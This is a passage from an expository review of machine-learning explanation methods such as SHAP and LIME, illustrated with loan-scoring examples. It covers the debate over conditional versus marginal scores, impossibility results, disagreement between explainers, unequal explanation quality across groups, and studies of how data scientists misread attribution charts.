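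The first row is the best argument against conditional scores. The model in that row ignores the bureau's column, but the column gets half of the credit because it carries the same information as the bank's. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then included body mass index in the explanation, although the model didn't use it. Its marginal scores were zero, but it received conditional credit, and the other features were scored as less important.

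If a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model but leaves in features that stand in for it, conditional scores can expose those proxies. Chen and colleagues concede that simply checking which features correlate with that characteristic would also work.

Conditional scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the first example, if account age is left out, the scores are 25 for missed payments and 15 for utilisation. If the analyst then adds an exact copy of utilisation, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give 26.7 for missed payments and 6.7 for each copy. The two copies add up to 13.3 instead of 15, and the score for missed payments has changed even though no prediction has. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures depending on whether they count a protected characteristic and its perfect proxy as one feature or two.

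Frye and colleagues proposed a fix for cases where the analyst knows that one feature causes another. Their method averages only over orders in which the cause comes before its effect, so a redundant effect gets no credit and the other scores stay the same. But the results then depend on how much the analyst knows or assumes about causes. Conditional scores also require a model of how the features relate, and mistakes in that model cause errors in the scores.

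### What the model uses and what causes the outcome

Those who favour marginal scores distinguish a person's real income from the number entered into the model. A change in real income may affect rent, savings and debts, but changing the number leaves every other input as it was, so overwriting it is a genuine intervention on the input. Janzing and colleagues made this argument in 2020, and *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) sets it out. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and concludes that nobody should use conditional scores with correlated features, because those scores treat correlation as causation.

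That conclusion is sound if the reader wants to know what a particular model does with its inputs. Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, reply to Kumar and colleagues that the right definition depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments.

The first used a logistic regression that predicted default on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by score and set up to ten of them, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. A real applicant also may not be able to make those changes.

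In the second experiment, the researchers took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. Conditional scores spread credit across each group and recovered more of the 40 genes, so a biologist choosing genes for laboratory tests would do better with them. But marginal scores also spread credit when the model was switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights across similar genes. Changing the model may be simpler than estimating conditional averages.

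Neither kind of score measures what causes the real outcome. If the applicant earning £26,000 gets a £5,000 raise, entering the new income lowers their predicted risk by 5 points. If the extra money also leaves them with one fewer missed payment on their record, the predicted risk falls by 13 points instead. These drops don't show that the applicant has become more likely to repay, because the model may have learned a pattern that doesn't hold when people's circumstances change. Some researchers define Shapley values for the causes of the real outcome, but to compute them an analyst needs to know how the features affect one another.

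### Irrelevant features that receive credit

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a broader objection in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, using a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. The tree outputs 1 if the first feature is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes", and 0 otherwise.

In one case, all four features are "no" and the output is 0. Changing any one of the last three features to "yes" would change the output to 1. As long as those three stay at "no", the output is 0 whatever the first feature is. Yet the first feature gets the largest Shapley score, 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

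The tree outputs 1 for three of the 16 possible inputs, and the first feature is "no" in all three. Learning that the first feature is "no" therefore doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. SHAP gives that feature a positive score, which the combined scores of the other features outweigh. This is a reasonable account of how the prediction moved from the average to 0, but it misleads a reader who assumes that the feature with the largest score decided the case.

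Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. They checked how often Shapley scores conflict with this definition across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, but this happened for only about 10% of all the inputs they checked. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1.9% of the functions and for 0.16% of the inputs.

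These rates are probably a poor guide to credit models, because the analysis treats all inputs as equally likely and gives every possible function the same weight, including arbitrary ones that training would rarely produce. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that ranking features by Shapley score doesn't always put relevant features above irrelevant ones.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proposed replacing Shapley values with a score that is zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones. Computing this score requires listing every minimal set of features that guarantees the output, which they admit is difficult for complex models.

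One can also keep Shapley's rule and change what it divides. If a coalition is worth 1 when its values guarantee the output and 0 when they don't, the first feature in the example gets zero and the other three get a third each, so the fault is in averaging the model's outputs, not in Shapley's rule. However, the new scores no longer account for the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and checking whether a coalition guarantees the output can be very hard for a large model.

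### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how badly scores can fail to predict the effect of a small change. The failure is easiest to see with a single feature, because the SHAP score is then the prediction minus the average prediction.

Nobody can tell from the score for income whether a small pay rise would lower an applicant's risk. For example, two models could both give a risk of 60% to an applicant on £20,000, with predictions that average 40% over the background data. Both give income a score of +20, but a small pay rise lowers the risk in the first model and raises it in the second, where the risk falls only at much higher incomes.

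The main theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each score must depend only on that feature's own function. SHAP meets both conditions. The theorem also requires that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models include functions made of straight-line pieces, as ordinary neural networks do. Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any model behaviour near the applicant's value, so a reader who relies on the scores alone has no guarantee of inferring that behaviour better than by random guessing.

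Bilodeau and colleagues proved a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply if the reader knows that the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties, which is a broader claim than the proof supports.

The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. They used each feature's score to guess whether raising or lowering its value would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP did little better than chance in almost every test. LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The experiments didn't include boosted trees, so a lender can't assume it would see the same results.

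People use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change, though its defenders can reasonably reply that it explains the distance from an average and was never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

Someone who wants to know the effect of a change can test it directly. In the experiments, the correct answers came from 20 copies of the case per feature, with only that feature changed. For a model with 50 features, that would take 1,000 model calls, compared with 214,800 for the default SHAP explanation described earlier. Guarantees require more calls. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that detecting a model's sensitivity to small changes in ten features, in any combination, with a success rate above 90% takes about 20,000 calls, even if the model's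 output can't change abruptly.

### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) identify conditions under which several types of explanation do help. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first published in 2025, they start with all the models that a reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the applicant's prediction rules out the trees that predict something else. An explanation is informative, by their definition, if it also rules out some set of predictions for a random sample of other applicants that was still possible after learning the applicant's prediction.

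By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can put each of the other applicants in a separate tiny box, predict anything for them, and still produce the same SHAP scores for the original applicant.

The same is true of models that add up a separate tree for each feature, if there is no limit on the trees' depth. This is surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such models exactly. A score of +10 for an income of £26,000 may be accurate, but if the model's output can jump at any income, the reader learns nothing from that score about an income of £26,100.

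Limiting a decision tree's depth makes SHAP informative. A tree with at most six questions on any path has at most 64 end values, so its predictions for some applicants restrict what it can predict for others. This is less reassuring for boosted models, because a sum of 500 such trees is equivalent to one tree up to 3,000 questions deep, and the proof for a tree that deep relies on samples of about 2^3,000 cases.

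Other explanations follow a similar pattern. Even for unlimited trees, an anchor is informative if it holds for 100% of the cases it covers, because the reader then knows the decision throughout a region, but not if it holds for 95%. A counterfactual is informative if it is the closest case with the opposite decision, since every closer case then has the same decision as the applicant. An arbitrary case with the opposite decision is informative only if the model is simple.

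An explanation counts as "informative" if it excludes even one set of predictions, which is a low bar. The negative results are severe in another way, because they depend on which models are possible and not on how likely each one is. So a data scientist with good reason to think that a model changes gradually can still learn from its scores. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations may be good enough for exploring data or debugging code. For legal or safety purposes, they suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is, so that the reader can draw sound conclusions.

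### A checklist for reporting scores

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that users should state them. They classify methods by five choices, of which three matter most for SHAP and LIME: what it means for a feature to be missing, what the explainer compares the case with, and how it generates altered inputs. They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature scores, and fill it in for an illustrative credit model:

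| What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| Features and how they are displayed | 14 columns of the credit table |
| Background data | 1,000 cases from the training data |
| Meaning of a missing feature | Marginal |
| How the explainer chooses coalitions | Exact calculation with TreeSHAP |
| Mathematical properties | Scores add up to the prediction; consistency and others |
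| Approximation error and random seeds | No sampling error |
| Check that scores depend on the model | Similarity below 0.1 to scores from a randomised model |
| Measure of faithfulness or stability | Error of 0.012 in predicting the effect of small random changes |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Filling in the table would prevent several of the mistakes described above. The first row states whether the scores are in probabilities or log-odds, the third identifies the comparison group, and the last records that two features overlap. The checklist is only a proposal, and it suits researchers and auditors better than loan officers, who would need someone to explain it. It also has no row for the decision the reader has to make. Bilodeau and colleagues would start with that decision, because an analyst who knows that the applicant wants to find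 out whether a higher income would help can answer with a few direct calls to the model.

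## When explanations of the same prediction disagree

A data scientist who runs both LIME and SHAP on one refused loan application may get different lists of reasons. Running either method again can change its list. Even an explainer with no sampling error might give different reasons if the bank had chosen another, equally accurate model that also refused the applicant. These disagreements have separate causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

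### Measuring agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two routinely used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, they looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Few cared about differences in the size of the scores, which 24 considered incomparable across methods.

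The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods rank five features for a refused applicant by the size of their scores, with the sign showing whether each raised or lowered the predicted risk:

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (+) | Missed payments (+) |
| 2 | Credit utilisation (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Income (+) | Account age (+) |
| 4 | Account age (+) | Credit utilisation (+) |
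| 5 | Loan size (+) | Loan size (+) |

The first four measures below use only the top three features, and the last two use all five.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
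| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 8/10 |
| Rank correlation | Closeness of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.7 |

To get the rank correlation, take the difference between each feature's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. Utilisation differs by two places, and income and account age by one each, so the sum is 6. With n features the correlation is

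1 − 6 × sum / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

The two explanations disagree about whether income counted for or against the applicant, despite a fairly high correlation of 0.7. Feature agreement can also be misleadingly high when there are few features to choose from. Two random top-five lists drawn from seven features share 71% of their entries on average.

### Two methods, one prediction

Some disagreement arises because the methods calculate different things. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace it to how methods treat interactions and dependent features. One of their examples is a model containing the term 3 × X₁ × X₂, where X₁ averages zero and X₂ is equally often 1 and −1. When both equal 1, a method that adds X₁ alone to the baseline gives it a score of 0, a method that removes X₁ from the complete case gives it 3, and Shapley's rule, which splits the joint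 effect, gives it 1.5. Dependent features cause the disagreement described earlier between marginal and conditional scores.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods to find out how much they disagree in practice. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs, while the other four use its gradients. One is the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case, and Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference case to the case being explained, then multiplies the result by the difference in the feature's value between the two.

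The tests used four datasets:

- **COMPAS:** 4,937 criminal defendants described by seven features and labelled by their risk score from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.
- **German Credit:** 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features.
- **AG News:** 127,600 sentences from news articles, sorted by topic.
- **ImageNet:** photographs of objects, with the explanations tested on 1,449 images from a related collection, PASCAL VOC.

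The researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on the two tabular datasets, though they could not apply the gradient methods to the tree models. They used one neural network for the news dataset and another for the images. They raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement they found.

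For the neural network on COMPAS, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit. For the top 11 words in the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

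On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. One would expect this if the first pair measures how steeply the output changes as a feature changes, and the second measures how much the feature contributed to the output.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network's predictions and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to show varying levels of agreement, so this figure is not an estimate of how often methods disagree.

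When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient × Input only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky because explanations are most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly. For example, one participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would have missed this sign.

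The study's best-known figure is that 86% of participants who had met disagreements in their own work resolved them by an arbitrary rule or not at all. That is 12 people out of 14. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to resolve disagreements. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness. Such a small sample is weak evidence for a general rate, although many respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues also didn't know how to check an explanation.

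### One method, run twice

LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the case each time it runs, so it fits a slightly different linear model. *S-LIME* (2021) reports an experiment in which LIME explained the same test case 100 times for a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast-cancer data. LIME picked five features each time, but only three appeared consistently. The lasso, which LIME can use to pick features, makes this worse because a small change in the sample can decide which of two nearly tied features it picks.

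A narrow kernel makes the scores noisier because it leaves fewer useful copies. Suppose a loan model has ten features and LIME divides each into four bins. Of 5,000 random copies, only about 18 will fall in the same bin as the applicant on at least seven features. If the kernel gives significant weight only to those, LIME estimates ten scores from about 18 points. *GLIME* (2023) identifies the same problem in images, where small kernel widths give most copies tiny weights and the scores converge slowly.

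More copies reduce this noise, but they don't correct errors caused by the kernel width, such as the vanishing scores described earlier. In an example from Garreau and von Luxburg, the model calculates 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores eight other features. With a width of 1, the two scores averaged about 11.4 and −4.1, even though a unit change in either feature moves the prediction by 10. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's score was zero. An analyst could rerun that explanation many times, get the same answer, and wrongly conclude that only the first feature matters. *Green LIME* (2025) says that how to choose the width is still unsettled.

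KernelSHAP's scores also vary between runs when it samples coalitions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on the same models and cases with realistic computing budgets, and found that the top features often changed, sometimes including the first, even when the model was confident in its prediction. Measuring the distance between two sets of scores can hide the problem. If the top two features swap scores of 0.10 and 0.09, the distance is tiny, but an applicant who is told only the main reason would be given a different one.

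Fixing the random seed makes the results repeatable, which helps with audits, but a different seed could still give a different explanation. TreeSHAP doesn't use sampling, so it gives the same scores every time for the same input. A small change to the input can still reorder them, as in the intrusion-detection tests described earlier.

### Equally accurate models

Many models can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Explanations of two models in the set can disagree even when each is correct about its own model.

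*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only the test cases that all five models put in the same class (about 68% of the total). In 35.4% of the 93,510 pairwise comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

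The type of model affects the explanation because a logistic regression adds up separate effects on the log-odds, whereas trees can learn interactions. Suppose income depends on the product of education and experience. Boosted trees can represent the product, so an explanation can credit both features. A logistic regression has to approximate it, and its explanation may give some of the credit to other features correlated with those two.

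The difference can affect a fairness audit. On a census dataset used to predict high incomes, XGBoost typically relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor who saw only the XGBoost explanations might not investigate sex.

The study probably overstates how much of the disagreement comes from the type of model. It used TreeSHAP to explain the trees and KernelSHAP to explain the logistic regression, so the explainer changed along with the model. When LIME explained all the models on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26. The study also counted predictions as the same whenever the models chose the same class, even if one predicted a risk of 51% and the other 99%. Another experiment retrained XGBoost with different random seeds and got identical rankings, which Thackshanaramana takes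 as proof that training variation doesn't contribute to the disagreement. But XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the experiment probably compared two copies of the same model. Neural networks start from random weights, and 34.4% of comparisons between them had a correlation below 0.5.

Different scores also don't prove that two models work differently inside, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions. They are evidence that the models differ, but some of the difference in scores may come from the explainer.

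### Proposed remedies

Averaging several runs of one method is sensible because it reduces sampling noise, much as a larger sample would. Averaging different methods is harder to defend. If LIME gives income +0.06 and SHAP gives it −0.08, the average is −0.01, which makes income seem not to matter when the methods disagree about its direction. For equally accurate models, Laberge and colleagues suggested in 2023 reporting only the parts of the ranking on which the models agree. This doesn't hide the disagreement, but it may leave the reader with a very short list.

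An analyst can choose between conflicting explanations by using a faithfulness score, which usually measures how well an explanation predicts the change in the model's output when somebody alters the input. The choice of alterations largely determines which explanation scores best. In the three-feature loan example, scores of 36, 26 and 10 do best on a test that removes one feature at a time from the full application, while 20, 10 and 2 do best on a test that adds one feature at a time to the baseline. SHAP's 27.3, 17.3 and 5.3 would do best on a test that weighted the coalitions as KernelSHAP does. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that came first on one faithfulness measure often came last on another. They reasonably recommend reporting several measures, but this can leave the analyst with a second disagreement to resolve.

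To show how uncertain an explanation is, a team can run the explainer several times and report how often each feature ranks in the top three. *BayLIME* (2020) measures how consistent repeated rankings are with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For equally accurate models, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlation between their explanations over every pair of models. When four models had an average above 0.7 for a case, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. A bank could send low-scoring cases to a person for review, but it would have to keep several models running. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate, because all the models or runs may share the same mistake.

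Sarpong and Commey argue that much reported disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. They advise analysts to check first that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then that both treat missing features the same way and start from the same baseline. The next step is to compare each method's result with one from a run that uses many more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after all these checks.

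*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a result by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME give the same scores on average if they alter the inputs in the same way. Herbinger and colleagues split the data into regions where methods agree. In their example, the three scores for X₁ become the same when the analyst looks only at cases where X₂ is 1. The reader then gets one explanation per region, with a rule for which region applies.

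A refused applicant who asks "why was I refused?" hasn't specified a comparison group or a rule for dividing joint effects. Several answers may therefore be correct, and the loan officer still has to give one. The bank can choose a method and a baseline in advance and use them for everybody, which at least stops staff from picking the most convenient explanation in each case. This choice is a policy decision that measuring agreement between explanations can't settle. Matching the method to the question also doesn't help when equally accurate models produce different explanations. The explanation of the deployed model is the right one for this refusal, but the applicant may take it as a fact about their finances when it partly reflects which model the bank happened to choose.

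### Worse explanations for some groups

An explainer can also be less reliable for some people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. It measured how well each explanation's simple model reproduced the opaque model's predictions, and compared the results by sex or race. The match differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% worse than the overall average.

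A surrogate's average agreement with the model can hide poor agreement for one group. If a surrogate matches the model for 95% of 900 applicants in one group and 74% of 100 in another, it still matches 93% overall. One cause is that a simple surrogate can't match the opaque model everywhere, and may fit it better in the region where one group's cases lie than where another's do. Rebalancing the groups, or giving more weight to those the surrogate fit poorly, reduced the gaps in agreement but didn't eliminate them. In a simulation of people making decisions with the explanations, larger gaps led to less equal accuracy across groups.

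Later studies found similar problems in language models. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found significant gender differences in the quality of explanations from every method it tested, even for models trained from scratch on unbiased data. The largest differences were in faithfulness and in sensitivity to small changes. A lender therefore can't assume that if a model is equally accurate for men and women, its explanations will be equally good for both.

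*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) narrowed the gaps by training a language model to suppress demographic information and to rely on the words that people had marked as reasons. It measured how closely SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores matched those words, which tests whether explanations look right to people but not whether they are faithful. The method also changes the model, so a bank that rents its model couldn't use it. The bank could still measure the quality of its explanations separately for each group, if it is allowed to hold data on group membership.

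## How data scientists and their organisations use the output

The most frequent readers of explanations are the people who built the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so described how organisations had used such tools.

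Feature attributions were the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common type of attribution. Machine-learning engineers and data scientists were the main readers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people affected by the model's decisions rarely saw an explanation. Most of the organisations using the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they probably cared more about explanations than the average company.

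### Why explanations stayed inside the organisation

Explanations often contradicted what domain experts believed, partly because the models had learned correlations with no causal basis. Organisations generally assumed that the experts were right, and some had a person check explanations before users saw them. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited. Three organisations raised privacy concerns. Organisations also lacked a way to decide what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly promoted explanations, but that providing them sometimes became a formality.

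One organisation used Shapley values, a model-agnostic method, to explain credit models for lenders. Before a launch, a lender's risk analysts checked whether the model relied on the same features a person would. Loan staff then saw how much each feature contributed as a percentage of the total, for example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customer-support staff could use these percentages to answer borrowers' questions, but borrowers did not receive the explanations directly.

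The percentages are easy to read but don't show how much the features changed the prediction in total. In the earlier loan example, missed payments accounted for 27.3 of the 50 points between the baseline and the prediction, which is also 55%. They could still account for 55% if all the features together had raised the risk by only half a point. The organisation also wrote that age "positively correlated with the predicted outcome", but a positive score for one applicant does not show a correlation.

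A second company detected drivers' facial expressions from video and used heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Its methods passed gradients back through the network, so they were not model-agnostic. On very small datasets, engineers could work out why the model had wrongly detected a smile. But they could not combine the heat maps from 100 million frames into a general explanation of the model's errors, because the same pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. Averaging scores makes sense for a feature like income in a credit table, which means the same thing in every row. LIME or SHAP scores for patches of an image would be just as hard to average as the heat maps. The company considered grouping similar heat maps, but people would have had to label each group by hand.

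An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar customers, so it used influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected a prediction. Influence functions are not model-agnostic, since they need the model's derivatives, and the insurer found them too slow to use with customers. Even when it let the calculation finish, many of the influential cases were outliers that affected every driver's prediction, so a customer asking about similar drivers would have seen some who were not similar at all.

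One healthcare organisation used a model-agnostic method to generate counterfactual explanations for applications to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. It hoped to flag errors and tell people how to correct them. Some of the suggested changes were not feasible, so the organisation built an interface where domain experts could restrict what the method could change.

### What the tools helped with

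Engineers found explanations useful as sanity checks. Engineers at the driver-monitoring company used gradient methods to discover that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The company reduced such problems by training a separate network for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or a yawn, and combining the results in a simple model. Model-agnostic explainers can find similar faults. LIME, for example, showed that a text classifier relied on message headers.

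The data scientists who had no explanation tools hoped such tools would show them where their models performed badly, which features they could drop, and whether changes in the incoming data would affect predictions. One wondered whether five features would work as well as 60. Those in finance also had to get their models through internal audits. Model-agnostic methods are not always the best choice even for these jobs. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that such methods were "likely overkill" for kernel methods, an older family of models.

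### Eleven data scientists and six problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use explanations to find faults. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task.

Eleven people from a large technology company each received 1994 census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP. The other six used an interpretable model from the InterpretML package, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and shows the user the curves. Everyone also got a printed tutorial.

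| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Gave 10% of high earners an age of 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Divided weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
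| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work well on current data | 10 |
| Too little evidence | Asked how to improve the model from 20 wrongly classified cases | 8 |

The researchers credited participants with noticing a problem if they showed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted to test further. Participants still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, while rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers' questions pointed towards the last two problems, and this raised the average. Participants spotted the four faults in the data only 11 times out of a possible 44.

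The false ages all belonged to high earners, so the model's predictions spiked at 38. One user of the interpretable model noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test, found that the result for age matched SHAP's, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same faulty data, so it could only repeat the error.

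Several participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used. Two distrusted them and made little use of them. One of these two, a SHAP user, became sceptical after failing to understand how the program calculated its scores.

### Charts with the wrong names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features with the smallest effects appeared the most important.

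The false names did not make people worse at reading the charts, which is unsurprising because anyone can find the third-longest bar whether or not its label is right. Participants were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but they were less confident that the model was, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. Users of the interpretable model were more sceptical of the rearranged version than SHAP users were.

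This doubt had little effect on what people said they would do. Few in any group explicitly raised suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds of participants rated the model favourably for deployment, 14.2% were neutral and 18.3% gave it a low rating. Ratings did not differ significantly between those who saw real charts and those who saw false ones. One participant who saw the rearranged SHAP charts wrote that they "help you infer reasonable things about the model", and then described how education, marriage and race would lead to a high income.

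Most participants could not say what the scores were. For the chart of a single prediction, only 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For the global chart, the figures were 1.9% and 48%. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

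Users of the interpretable model answered the reading questions more accurately than SHAP users, with more confidence and less mental effort. They still made many mistakes. The study compared two software packages with different charts and different underlying models. Some of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, though they registered their main comparisons before analysing the survey.

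In the study, SHAP explained a boosted-tree model using its fast routine for trees, so slow computation and sampling noise did not cause the participants' difficulties. A model-agnostic explainer would have added both. The study had no group working without either tool, so it could not show whether the tools improved or worsened people's judgement.

### Ready-made charts against doing the work

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) divided 119 practitioners among five set-ups using the 1994 census data, and asked each person five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. The control group got a boosted-tree model without any ready-made explanations. They could write their own code, and optional hints gave them some code and a link to an explainer.

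Two groups got fixed charts, either from SHAP or from an interpretable model. The other two got interactive programs, either Google's What-If Tool with SHAP scores or Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the interpretable model. In both programs, they could edit a case and see how the prediction changed.

| | Control | SHAP charts | Interpretable model's charts | What-If Tool | Explanation Dashboard |
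|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Mental effort, out of 7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Hints used, out of 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

All four groups with explanation tools did worse than the control group. Each question had five options, two of which the researchers counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average. The four groups did hardly better than that.

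The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People quickly find a plausible answer in a clear chart, so they stop looking. The interactive programs were meant to encourage more careful thought, but users found them tiring, and one described the What-If Tool as "extremely burdensome to navigate".

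The answers fit this theory only partly. To test it, the researchers had included wrong options that looked plausible from the chart or from common assumptions about income. By their counts, people with the interpretable model's charts chose these options 46% of the time, but SHAP users chose them only 38% of the time, compared with 35% in the control group. Most of the SHAP users' extra errors were wrong answers that the researchers had not designed to look plausible. These made up 19% of SHAP users' choices and 6% of the control group's, so some SHAP users may simply have been confused.

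The time difference is also hard to interpret, because the control group had to find or write the code for its explanations. The control group used twice as many hints as the SHAP group, and one of those hints included a chart explaining a single prediction. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of working through an explanation with some guidance than about the effect of having no explanation. The gap in accuracy was less than one question in five.

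Participants who were less sure of their answers and those who suspected errors in the data tended to score higher. Experience with machine learning did not make people less likely to settle for a good-enough answer. A team could therefore ask its data scientists to write down what they expect before they see a chart, or to list possible faults before they approve a model, though the study didn't test either idea.

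### What has changed since 2020

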